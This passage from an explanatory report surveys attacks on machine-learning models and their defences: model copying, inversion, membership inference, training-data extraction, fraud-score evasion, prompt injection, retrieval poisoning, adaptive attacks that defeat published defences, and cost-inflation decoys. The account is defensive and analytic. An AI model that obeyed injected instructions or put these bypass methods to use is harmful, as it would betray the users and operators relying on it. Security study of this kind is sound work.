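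Javaheri and colleagues then tested a defence that providers use. Many LLMs write out their reasoning before answering, and providers return only a summary of it because the full text is valuable for training. The researchers collected summaries and answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6, and had a weak open model expand them into plausible full reasoning. For comparison, they used another attack to obtain the hidden reasoning of Claude and GPT. After reinforcement learning, copies trained on the expanded summaries did about as well at mathematics as copies trained on the hidden reasoning. The copies had at most 3 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to the largest models or to other subjects. It does undermine any defence that its developers tested only right after distillation, before reinforcement learning.

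Providers report copying on a far larger scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes about 13 million to the Chinese company MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Lawfare reports that Google has cited an attack of 100,000 queries to Gemini. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that in September 2026 three US security agencies named six Chinese companies and alleged that Moonshot had drawn on 18 American models.

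These accusations come from the accused companies' competitors and a rival government. Anthropic bases its attributions on internet addresses, request metadata and reports from other companies, most of which outsiders cannot check. Javaheri and colleagues note that similar allegations against DeepSeek in 2025 met with a rebuttal before resurfacing. Counts of exchanges don't measure how much the copies improved. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science policy chief, argued that models built this way would prove unreliable as countermeasures improve. The experiments with reinforcement learning suggest otherwise, at least for small models.

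When a business rents an LLM, model copying is mostly the provider's problem, unless the business buys access through a reseller involved in the copying. Anthropic found resellers that mixed requests meant to copy a model with ordinary customers' requests. One of these resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. A bank that buys cheap access from such a reseller could lose service without warning when the provider closes the accounts.

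### Reconstructing faces from a classifier

Model inversion works backwards from a model's answers to the data behind them. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart introduced the best-known version in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (2015). They attacked a classifier that matched photographs to 40 people. The attacker picks a person, starts with an arbitrary image and keeps adjusting the pixels to raise the probability that the classifier assigns to that person. This produced a blurred but recognisable face.

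Recovering one face through queries alone takes about 20,600 queries, and recovering all 40 takes about 800,000. Tramèr and colleagues extracted an approximate copy of the classifier with 41,216 queries, then ran the inversion on the copy. The faces looked the same as those recovered from the original. Extraction can therefore be a first step towards a privacy breach, even when the model has little commercial value.

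The attack succeeded because each class was one person, so a typical example of the class looked like that person. A fraud model has only two classes, so an input that maximises its score would be a composite of fraudulent payments rather than any one customer's record. Some models, such as kernel logistic regression, a less common method, store individual training examples and compare new inputs with them. Tramèr and colleagues trained one on handwritten digits and recovered images close to the stored examples by treating those examples as unknowns and solving for them. The embeddings in a retrieval store can also reveal the text they represent.

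### Testing whether a record was in the training data

Membership inference is a narrower attack that tries to determine whether a particular record was in the model's training data. Finding someone's record in the training data of the bank's fraud model would reveal little more than that the person is a customer, but if a model was trained only on customers in debt, it would reveal the person's debt.

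Membership inference, which tries to determine whether a record was in a model's training data, relies on models giving more confident answers on their training examples than on new ones. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2017), trained "shadow" models on data similar to the target's. They knew which records each shadow model was trained on, so they could train another classifier to distinguish the models' answers on those records from their answers on others. They then applied this classifier to models that Google's and Amazon's services had trained on 10,000 shopping records. Its median accuracy was 94% for Google's and 74% for Amazon's, where guessing would score 50%.

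An attack's average accuracy can hide the difference between one that is slightly better than guessing for everyone, which exposes nobody with confidence, and one that is useless against most people but certain about a few. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2022) therefore counts how many members an attack identifies when it wrongly flags very few non-members. The paper also introduces a stronger attack, the likelihood-ratio test, in which the attacker trains many shadow models, half with the record in question and half without it, and compares the target model's answer with those of both groups.

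Suppose the shadow models trained with a customer's record give the correct answer log-odds of 3 on average, and those trained without it give 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups. The target model gives 2.9. Assuming normal distributions, that result is about five times as likely if the record was in the training data than if it wasn't. Comparing the two groups accounts for how hard the record is to classify. A model gives a confident answer for a very ordinary payment whether or not it trained on it, so confidence alone doesn't show that the record was in the training data. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images in 100 classes, the test identified 27.6% of the training images while wrongly flagging 0.1% of other images.

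Membership tests have done much worse on the data used to pretrain LLMs. Duan, Suri and colleagues, in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), ran several attacks on open models with up to 12 billion parameters. For most kinds of text, the attacks ranked a random member above a random non-member less than 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Pretraining usually passes over a huge collection about once, so any one passage has little effect on the weights. Members and non-members also overlap, because much of a new web page consists of phrases that appear elsewhere. Some earlier tests had looked successful because the members were older than the non-members, so the attack could separate them by date or topic.

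The attacks in that study were also fairly weak, because stronger ones require training dozens of shadow LLMs, which few people can afford. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained them for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), using models of up to 1 billion parameters. The likelihood-ratio test beat guessing, but the same measure stayed below 70% under realistic training conditions. A near-chance result from an attack that uses little compute is therefore weak evidence that the training data are safe.

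Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, carries more risk. The set may hold only a few thousand texts, and the developer often trains on it several times, so each text has more influence. An attacker can also compare the fine-tuned model with the public base model, which hasn't seen the fine-tuning data. *Practical Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Large Language Models via Self-prompt Calibration* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports an attack that reached about 90% on the ranking measure. If the bank fine-tuned its assistant on past complaints, those complaints would be far more exposed than the base model's pretraining data.

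### Making an LLM repeat its training text

An LLM can also reproduce passages of its training data word for word. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated 600,000 samples from GPT-2 and looked for text to which the model assigned a suspiciously high probability. One sign was that GPT-2 gave a passage a much higher probability than a smaller model did. Of the 1,800 candidates they picked, 604 were copied from the training data, and some of these contained people's names, phone numbers and email addresses.

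Chat models are harder to exploit because further training teaches them to answer questions instead of continuing arbitrary text. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got around this by asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After many repetitions, it sometimes produced unrelated text instead, part of which matched web pages exactly. They extracted more than 10,000 distinct matching passages with about $200 of queries. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues bypassed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's restrictions and got it to reproduce almost all of a Harry Potter novel. GPT-4.1 stopped after about 4% of the same book.

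These results are compatible with the near-chance membership tests, which average over ordinary passages that appeared about once in the training data. Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) that memorisation increases with model size, the number of times a passage appears in the training data and the length of the prompt that precedes it. A famous novel appears online in thousands of copies and excerpts, unlike a single complaint in a pretraining collection. But a standard letter or a password pasted into many documents might appear often enough in a company's fine-tuning set to be memorised. Removing duplicates and secrets before training is a simple precaution.

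### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, which limits the influence of any one training record, requires some randomness in training. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let S be any set of models that training might produce. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S,

Pr[training on D gives a model in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[training on D′ gives a model in S] + δ

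A small ε means that one record hardly changes the odds of any outcome, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions.

A limit on membership inference follows directly. Let D contain a certain customer's record and D′ leave it out, and let S be all the models that would lead an attacker to declare the customer a member. The left side is then the rate of true positives, and the probability on the right is the rate of false positives:

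true positives ≤ e^ε × false positives + δ

With ε = 1, δ near 0 and a false positive rate of 1%, an attacker can identify at most about 2.7% of members. If half of all candidates were members, at most 73% of the flagged candidates would be members. The limit applies to any attack on the model, even by someone with the weights and unlimited time, so it does not depend on restricting queries.

The guarantee weakens quickly as ε grows. At 1% false positives, the formula no longer rules out an attacker who catches every member once ε exceeds 4.6. Researchers often report results for ε = 8. Training at that level may still defeat known attacks, but the evidence comes from experiments rather than the proof. The guarantee also applies to a single record, and a customer may have many. If five of a customer's payments are in the training data, ε = 1 per payment becomes ε = 5 for the customer, and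 the formula no longer limits the attacker at 1% false positives. A bank that wants to protect customers has to define a record as everything it holds on one person, which requires more noise.

The usual method of training with differential privacy caps the influence of each example on every update to the weights, then adds random noise. This reduces the model's accuracy. Abadi, Chu and colleagues reported the following results in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016), with δ = 0.00001.

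| Task | Without privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.3% | 97% | 95% |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 80% | 73% | 67% |

Later researchers narrowed the gap. De, Berrada and colleagues reached 81.4% accuracy on the photographs at ε = 8 in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (2022), using a larger network and much more computation. Differential privacy still makes LLMs much less capable. In 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model trained from scratch with ε = 2, and judged it about as capable as non-private models from five years earlier. Starting from a public model and applying differential privacy only to the fine-tuning usually reduces capability much less, but it leaves the pretraining data unprotected.

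Fraud detection is a difficult case because the noise reduces accuracy most for rare groups. Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov found in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019) that accuracy fell furthest for classes with few examples. Only 0.08% of payments in the bank's data are fraudulent, so missed frauds would barely change overall accuracy. The bank would need to measure how many frauds a private model misses.

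Differential privacy does not stop model extraction. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a training procedure that ignores its data and sets every weight to zero. This procedure is perfectly private, but anyone can recover the weights with a few queries.

### Rounding, query limits and monitoring

Simpler defences change only the interface. If the logistic regression from the start of this section rounded its probabilities to two decimals, the attacker would get 0.62, 0.92 and 0.38, and would calculate a bias of 0.49 and weights of 1.95 and −0.98, which is still a very close copy. With one decimal, the bias and weights would be 0.41, 1.79 and −0.81, which is worse but still useful. Tramèr and colleagues observed the same pattern in their experiments. Rounding to four or five decimals had no effect on their equation-solving attack, and even at two decimals the attack did much better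 than attacks that use only labels. Rounding protected some decision trees more, because it gave different leaves the same score.

Removing scores multiplied the number of queries needed by 20 to 100 in their tests. Removing them is worthwhile if outsiders don't need them, but it does not reliably prevent membership inference. In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2021), Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues altered a record slightly and checked whether the model's label changed. Labels tend to be more stable around training examples, and this signal often worked about as well as the confidence score.

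Query limits help when an attack needs many queries from one identifiable customer. A limit of a few thousand queries a day would delay an attacker who needs 100,000, but a limit low enough to stop an attack that needs only 88 would make most scoring services useless. Limits per account do little against organised copying. The campaigns that Anthropic describes averaged fewer than 700 exchanges per account.

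Monitoring looks for suspicious patterns in the queries. In the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, two detectors recognised an attack that generated its questions from templates and follow-ups, but they could barely distinguish attacks that used ordinary-looking questions from normal use. Anthropic says it compares accounts because a prompt that may look harmless on its own becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts. Javaheri and colleagues consider this kind of monitoring more promising than altering individual answers, but they believe providers have so far detected most campaigns only in hindsight. Moonshot's and DeepSeek's alleged campaigns had produced many exchanges before Anthropic reported them.

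Some providers refuse requests in a sensitive field instead. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists only one case of misuse involving the company's strongest class of models, an attempted distillation. According to Javaheri and colleagues, it targeted cybersecurity skills and was reportedly foiled because the model refused to answer such questions. This approach works when most customers don't need answers in that field.

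A provider can also try to prove copying afterwards by hiding a statistical signal in its answers and looking for it in a suspect model. Liu and colleagues tested three such schemes and found that the signal often failed to carry over into the copy. When it did carry over, paraphrasing the answers before training the copy weakened the signal, but also made the copy much less like the original. They also tested a method that compares a suspect model's answers with the original's. It did not consistently rank copies above unrelated models, so a provider that relied on it could accuse the wrong company.

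For the bank's fraud model, the most useful of these measures is to return only a decision to outsiders and keep the score inside the bank. Colleagues and partners who need scores can get rounded ones through named accounts with query limits. These measures don't protect the training data from someone who obtains the model file, or change what someone can learn from response times. The bank also needs differential privacy if the training records are sensitive enough to justify the resulting loss of accuracy.

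## Laboratory experiments on inputs crafted to change a model's output

An attacker who has a copy of a fraud model can prepare an evasion attack by testing payments on the copy until one passes. Prompt injection is the counterpart for LLMs. In experiments on both attacks, the measured success rate depends heavily on what the researchers let the attacker change and how many attempts they allow.

### Evading a fraud score

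Suppose the bank scored payments with a simple formula and flagged any score above zero:

score = 0.004 × amount in euros + 1.2 if the payee is new + 0.8 if it is night − 3

| Payment to a new payee | Calculation | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| €600 at night | 2.4 + 1.2 + 0.8 − 3 | 1.4 | Flagged |
| €600 by day | 2.4 + 1.2 − 3 | 0.6 | Flagged |
| €300 at night | 1.2 + 1.2 + 0.8 − 3 | 0.2 | Flagged |
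| €300 by day | 1.2 + 1.2 − 3 | −0.6 | Passed |

A fraudster who wants €600 can wait until morning and send two payments of €300. The formula has no feature that counts recent payments, so it passes both.

With three features, trial and error is enough. For a larger model, an attacker who has the weights can calculate the gradient, which shows how much the score changes for a small change in each feature. In the three-feature model, the gradient is the same for every payment: 0.004 per euro, 1.2 for the payee and 0.8 for the time of day. In a neural network, the gradient differs from one input to the next, so the attacker takes a small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest, recalculates the gradient and repeats, keeping the total change within a set limit. Biggio and colleagues described gradient-based evasion in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2013).

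Gradient-based attacks don't work directly on decision trees. A tree's output stays constant until a feature crosses a threshold, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Attackers have to search by querying the tree, or attack a neural network trained to imitate the tree.

### Why the altered payment has to be a possible one

Much of the research on evasion used images, where almost any small change to the pixels still produces a valid image. Payment data is more constrained. A gradient attack on the formula above might change "new payee" from 1 to −0.2, and the €600 night payment would then score −0.04 and pass. But −0.2 is not a valid value for that field, and the bank fills in the field itself.

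In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) attacked a neural network that predicted defaults on Lending Club loans. When the attack could change anything in a loan record, only about one in a thousand of the decisions it reversed involved a valid record, or 3.7 records on average. The others broke rules such as the formula that links the monthly instalment to the amount, interest rate and term. A tester who discarded the invalid records would have concluded that the model was safe.

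They then had the attack recalculate the instalment after every step, which produced 2,071 valid reversals in a test set of roughly 26,800 loans. When they also barred it from altering fields that a borrower can't change, such as credit-bureau records, the number rose to 2,832, probably because changes to those fields had been making some loan records invalid.

On a dataset of online card payments, the same restriction cut valid reversals from 94 to 4. Many of the features that predicted fraud there were ones an attacker couldn't change. The bank's fraud model is probably closer to this case, since most of its features come from stored history. A fraudster can still shape some of that history in advance. In the simple formula, sending the payee €1 first would make the payee known, and a €600 daytime payment would then score −0.6.

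The evidence on tree models is weaker because Zeng and colleagues tested them only with attacks that ignored the rules, then removed the invalid records. On the online payment data, trees ranked last of three model types when every altered record counted, but first when only valid ones did. A bank that relied on the first ranking could easily choose the wrong model.

### Adversarial training, input checks and certified smoothing

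Adversarial training generates attacks during training and teaches the model the correct answer for each. Checking inputs for anomalies needs less computation. Zeng and colleagues tested a version of this defence that clips any number more than three standard deviations from the average. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which shows how well a model ranks frauds or defaults above other cases. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of frauds or defaults in the data. These results are all for the neural network, under attacks that followed the rules.

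| Data | No attack, no defence | Attack, no defence | Attack, adversarial training | Attack, clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan defaults | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 |
| Online card payments | 0.433 | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 |
| Simulated card payments | 0.626 | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 |

Adversarial training helped on all three datasets, but clipping did not help on any of them. The attack moved each number by at most a tenth of a standard deviation, so the altered values looked ordinary. Clipping may also remove real signs of fraud, such as an exceptionally large amount.

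The training attacks were as large as the test attacks, so these results don't show what would happen if a fraudster made larger changes. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) acknowledges that its simulated attacks leave out the verification checks and incentives that shape real borrower fraud.

Certified smoothing gives a guarantee instead of a test result. The bank adds random noise to many copies of an input, scores each copy and takes the majority decision. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ and a share p of the copies get the winning answer, then no change smaller than

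r = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the majority decision. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations. For the €600 night payment, with noise of σ = €200 on the amount, the formula would flag 96% of the copies. Φ⁻¹(0.96) is about 1.75, so r is about €350. This agrees with the formula, which flags night payments to new payees above €250.

The guarantee covers every attack method, but only for small changes to numbers. If a fraudster waits until morning, a yes-or-no feature such as whether the payment was made at night changes, and the certificate for the amount no longer applies. Certified accuracy is also modest on hard tasks. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reports a guaranteed correct answer for 49% of images on the standard ImageNet test, against changes with a total size of up to 0.5, where a single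 colour value ranges from 0 to 1.

### Why an LLM confuses instructions with data

An LLM receives instructions and data as a single sequence of tokens. Developers therefore add markers that show which parts of a prompt came from the operator, the user or a document, and train the model to give the operator priority. But the markers are also tokens, and the model has only learned a tendency to respond to them in a certain way, which unusual text can override. Zhou and colleagues point out that current models have no mechanism that enforces the boundaries between these parts.

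Deleting every instruction from incoming documents would not work either. The bank's rulebook is largely instructions that the assistant is supposed to apply, and a customer's letter may legitimately ask for a refund. The wording of a sentence is often not enough to determine whether the assistant should act on it, because that depends on who wrote it and what the analyst asked for.

Retrieval can let outsiders put text into a model's prompt. If the bank adds customers' complaints to its document store, an attacker can plant a passage in a complaint, and an analyst's question on a similar subject can bring that passage into the prompt. The analyst has done nothing wrong and may never see the passage. EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, could be exploited this way.

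The passage need not contain an instruction. According to *PoisonedRAG*, published by Zou, Geng and colleagues in 2024, text planted in a retrieval store must be similar enough to the target question for the application to select it, and must lead the model to the attacker's chosen answer. A false statement can meet both conditions. Planting five texts per question in a store of millions produced the chosen answer about 90% of the time. The researchers chose the questions in advance and assumed that the attacker could add documents. Write access to the store is therefore an important control for the bank, and outsiders' text should be kept in a separate store from the rulebook.

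### Benchmarks with fixed attacks

*AutoPI* (2026) explains how most prompt injection benchmarks work. Each case pairs a user's task, such as paying a bill, with an attacker's task, such as sending money elsewhere. The researchers place the attacker's text in something the agent will read. A program then checks whether the agent's actions completed the attacker's task. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which they did.

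*InjecAgent*, from Zhan, Liang and colleagues in 2024, has 1,054 such cases. An agent based on GPT-4 carried out the attacker's task in 24% of them. *InjecAgent* gave the agent prepared inputs, however, instead of letting it work through a whole task. *AgentDojo*, from Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues in the same year, runs agents in simulated banking, messaging, travel and office systems, where their actions change the data. It has 97 user tasks and 629 test cases that pair a user task with an attack. It also measures how many of the user's tasks the agent completes, because an agent could resist every attack by refusing to do anything.

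Both benchmarks came with attack texts that researchers had written beforehand. A developer can build a defence that recognises these texts but fails on others, and many published defences have had this weakness.

### Attacks that adapt to the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. Most were originally reported to stop nearly all attacks. The researchers used automated methods that propose an attack, run it against the defended system, score the result and revise the attack. Most of the defences failed against these methods more than 90% of the time.

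*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a weaker attacker who didn't know which defence was in place and learned only whether each attempt had succeeded. An LLM revised each attack over just six rounds.

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks where text came from | As low as 1% | Over 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
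| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to resist injected text | 2% | 96% | Nasr and colleagues |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | 0% | 28% | Ma and colleagues |
| DataFilter | Filters suspicious text | 12.6% | 33.4% | Ma and colleagues |
| DRIFT | Limits actions, with an LLM as judge | 2.6% | 6.4% | Ma and colleagues |

The figures from Ma and colleagues are for agents based on GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly weak model. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the adaptive attack beat PIGuard only 4.6% of the time. Nasr and colleagues beat the same filter 71% of the time, but their attack had access to the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which an outsider normally can't see. The two results suggest that a bank should keep such scores private.

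Nasr and colleagues compared automated attacks with attacks by participants in a public competition on a subset of scenarios. Automated search succeeded in 69% of these scenarios, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. A defence that survives automated testing may therefore still fail against a skilled person.

The wording of the user's request also affects how often attacks succeed. Ma and colleagues grouped tasks by how far the user let outside text determine the agent's actions. With no defence, attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5% of cases where the user asked the agent to do whatever a document said, and in at most 63.9% where the user had named the action. When the analyst asks the assistant to "handle this complaint", a malicious request can look like part of the job, which makes it hard for a filter to detect.

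### Results for current models

Recent models resist injected text much better than GPT-4 did, but the results vary with the setting and the number of attempts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attempt counted as successful only if the agent did the harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, gave no sign of it in its final reply. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and participants succeeded against every model.

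Even at a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, an attacker would have a 63% chance of at least one success in 200 attempts if the attempts were independent. In practice they aren't independent, because attacks succeed after far fewer attempts in some scenarios than in others. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's own figures for Claude Opus 4.6, and *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested web-browsing agents, first with fixed texts and then with up to 64 revised attempts per task.

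| Model | Setting | One attempt or fixed text | Repeated attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Writing code | 0% | 0% after 200 | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | VentureBeat |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Browsing | 2.1% | 30.7% after up to 64 | *BrowseSafe++* |
| GPT-5.5 | Browsing | 0.5% | 65.2% after up to 64 | *BrowseSafe++* |
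| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Browsing | 2.9% | 92.9% after up to 64 | *BrowseSafe++* |

GPT-5.5 would have looked safer than Sonnet 5 on the fixed texts alone, but the adaptive test reversed that order. Attacks that had to change the state of an application succeeded less often than those that only had to alter an agent's answer. For Sonnet 5, the rates were 7.9% and 40.6%. An analyst who relies on a false summary can still make a costly mistake.

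Providers report further progress since then. According to The Decoder, Anthropic recorded no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. On a benchmark from Gray Swan, the security company that ran the competition, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 calls it the company's most robust model yet on an external test of indirect injection, and OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. The absence of successful attacks in 129 scenarios is good evidence of improvement, but even if the scenarios were a random sample, the true success rate could still be about 2%.

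*INFUSE* (2026), which ran 41,824 attack trials on 19 models, found that greater capability did not by itself make a model robust, so choosing the most capable model is not a reliable defense. It also found that safety filters designed for chat worked poorly on text hidden in an agent's surroundings. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-5.6 resisted attacks typed by the user better than those that arrived through tools and outside content. A business that tests its assistant only by typing attacks into the chat window could therefore overestimate its security.

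These percentages don't measure the chance that a given company will suffer an attack. The competition's participants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, and Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound for attacks of this kind rather than a frequency of real ones. The number of successful attacks also depends on how many attempts attackers make. If two of the bank's 100,000 complaints contained an injection and 30% of injections worked, the bank should expect 0.6 successes. One determined attacker who sent hundreds of revised complaints could greatly increase that number without changing the benchmark rate.

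A low attack success rate also cannot prove that a defence is sound. Nasr and colleagues argue that a test can at most fail to break it. A single successful attack shows that a weakness exists, so adaptive benchmarks are most useful for rejecting weak defences and for comparing products under the same conditions.

### Limiting what untrusted text can trigger

Filters and training are meant to make the model less likely to follow injected text. Another approach is to accept that the model will sometimes follow it and restrict what can happen next. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed CaMeL, the best-known design of this kind, in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes CaMeL's parts.

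Suppose the analyst asks the assistant to refund a customer the amount stated in a letter. CaMeL would handle the request in these steps:

1. A planning model sees only the analyst's request. It writes a short program: read the letter, extract the amount, pay that amount to the account on file.
2. A second model reads the letter and returns the amount. It has no tools.
3. An ordinary program, the interpreter, runs the plan and labels every value with its source. It knows that the amount came from the letter and the account number from the bank's records.
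4. Before each payment, the interpreter checks the labels against the bank's policy. The policy might require that account numbers never come from a customer's letter.

If the letter contains an instruction to email the customer database to a stranger, it may fool the second model, but the plan has no step that sends email. The letter can at most change the amount, and the policy could cap amounts that come from letters.

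*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) examines the 144 pairings of tasks and attacks in AgentDojo's banking tests. In 97 of them, the attack needs an action that would never appear in the plan, so separating the two models is generally enough. Stopping the other 47 requires checking where each value came from. The researchers built an agent on this principle and gave a computer-checked proof that the system tracks these sources correctly. The agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

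In both failures, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Tracking can establish that the payment details came from the file the user had authorised the agent to follow, but not whether that file is genuine. CaMeL's developers consider this case beyond what their design can prevent.

*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) found that simpler designs that only restrict which tools an agent may use are generally weak against attacks that leave the user's task in place but tamper with a decision within it, for example by falsifying a value. Restricting tools cut the success rate of these attacks only from 17.0% to 15.4%, because the agent still used the expected tools. A filter reduced the success rate of attacks that changed the agent's objective to 2.4%, but 12.1% of attacks that gave the agent false information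 about the current state still succeeded.

### What those designs cost in usefulness

Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL completed only 37.5% of the banking tasks with its policy checks on. Some tasks require acting on untrusted text, which a strict policy forbids. With the checks off, CaMeL completed about twice as many tasks, but some attacks succeeded. In two runs, the planning model had written a program that would carry out any instructions in a file, which defeated the separation of the two models.

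Their own agent retained roughly twice as much usefulness as CaMeL because its plans can include explicit approval of a piece of untrusted data. The planning model sets these approvals before it receives any outside text, and a reviewer can inspect them. Both successful attacks relied on such an approval.

Researchers disagree about how serious the loss of usefulness is. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss from CaMeL comparatively modest and expects it to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, CaMeL was the most effective defence overall but also reduced usefulness the most on four of five models. Progent, which limits the agent's tools according to the user's request, reduced it by at most 7 percentage points. The filters PIGuard and ProtectAI cut the number of completed tasks by a quarter to a half because they also removed harmless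 text that the agent needed.

These designs also use more computation. *CapLite* (2026), which tested agents based on small models, reports that CaMeL let through 20 of 13,935 attacks but used 93,700 tokens per task, against 28,000 with no defence. The paper's own design, also called CapLite, let through none, used 17,100 tokens per task and was about as useful as CaMeL. Progent completed 40.6% of tasks under attack, compared with about 29% for CapLite, but let through 676 attacks.

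*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) observes that some defences stop an agent from doing any task that depends on what it reads, and that others need a person to step in. The bank may find that limit acceptable for an assistant that can pay refunds. An assistant that only drafts replies needs fewer restrictions, since the analyst reads each draft before sending it. For an assistant that can start payments, TechRepublic recommends that a person approve each payment and that ordinary code check the user's authorisation for every tool call. Approval helps only if the analyst compares the payment details with a source that the attacker couldn't alter.

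### Inputs that inflate cost

An attacker can also do damage while leaving the answer correct, by making the model write more reasoning, which the provider charges for. In *OverThink* (2025), Kumar, Roh and colleagues placed harmless but laborious puzzles, unrelated to the user's question, in documents that a reasoning model would retrieve. The models worked on the puzzles first and then usually answered the question correctly, but they were up to 18 times slower on one set of questions and up to 46 times slower on another.

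Suppose the bank's assistant normally uses 500 reasoning tokens per question, at $10 per million tokens, so each question costs half a cent. With 46 times as many reasoning tokens, a question would cost 23 cents, and 10,000 such questions a day would cost $2,300 instead of $50. The analysts would notice the delay but find nothing wrong with the answers. A filter that looks for harmful instructions may not catch a puzzle, because the puzzle contains no forbidden request.

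The factor of 46 is a maximum from a laboratory test, and an attacker would still need to get a decoy into documents that the assistant retrieves often. The remedy is also simpler than for other injections, because the bank can cap the reasoning tokens and time allowed for each request and set an alert for questions that use far more than usual. A tight cap will cut off some difficult but legitimate questions, so the bank should set it from its own records of normal use. The fraud model hardly needs such a cap, since it uses about the same small amount of computation for every payment.

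## Tests of redaction, access permissions and local models on the customer's side

A bank can cap reasoning tokens or restrict an agent's tools without the provider's help. It can also install 20 of the 50 defences that Zhou and colleagues assessed in their November 2026 review. Only a provider could install the other 30, which include every cryptographic and hardware method. Of the 20, twelve deal with manipulated inputs, two protect examples that a developer puts in prompts, and one tests whether the provider is running the advertised model. Only five hide a customer's data from the provider, all by changing what the customer sends. A bank can also control which documents enter a prompt, or run an LLM on its own servers.

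### Replacing names and account numbers

Suppose Maria Keller complains that Hotel Adler refused her card, and gives her account number, 40718825. She adds that she won last year's national chess championship and that people at the hotel recognised her. Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Redactor*, describe how software on the customer's side can redact such a text:

1. The gateway searches the prompt for sensitive values.
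2. It replaces each value with a label that shows its type, such as PERSON-1, ORG-1 or ACCOUNT-1. A name that appears twice gets the same label both times, so the LLM can tell that both mentions refer to one person.
3. It keeps the list of labels and originals in memory and sends the altered prompt.
4. When a draft reply to PERSON-1 comes back, it puts "Maria Keller" in place of the label and discards the list.

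Chat applications normally resend the earlier conversation with each follow-up question. *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) therefore keeps two histories, a readable one for the user and a redacted one for the provider. The gateway must also redact any passages that retrieval adds to the prompt.

Patterns can find values with a fixed format, such as 16 digits in a row. Jathanna's system then applies the checksum built into card numbers, so it doesn't mistake an order number for a card. But a mistyped card number fails the checksum and may go to the provider. Names have no fixed format, so finding them takes a small model trained to label people, places and organisations. Presidio, a widely used open-source tool from Microsoft, combines patterns with such a model. Agyemang and colleagues measured how often sensitive values in 500 invented documents got through.

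| Type of value | Missed by patterns alone | Missed by patterns and Presidio |
|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 0% | 0% |
| Postal addresses | 100% | 6.0% |
| Names of people | 100% | 12.3% |
| Names of organisations | 100% | 25.9% |
| Employee numbers | 100% | 79.8% |

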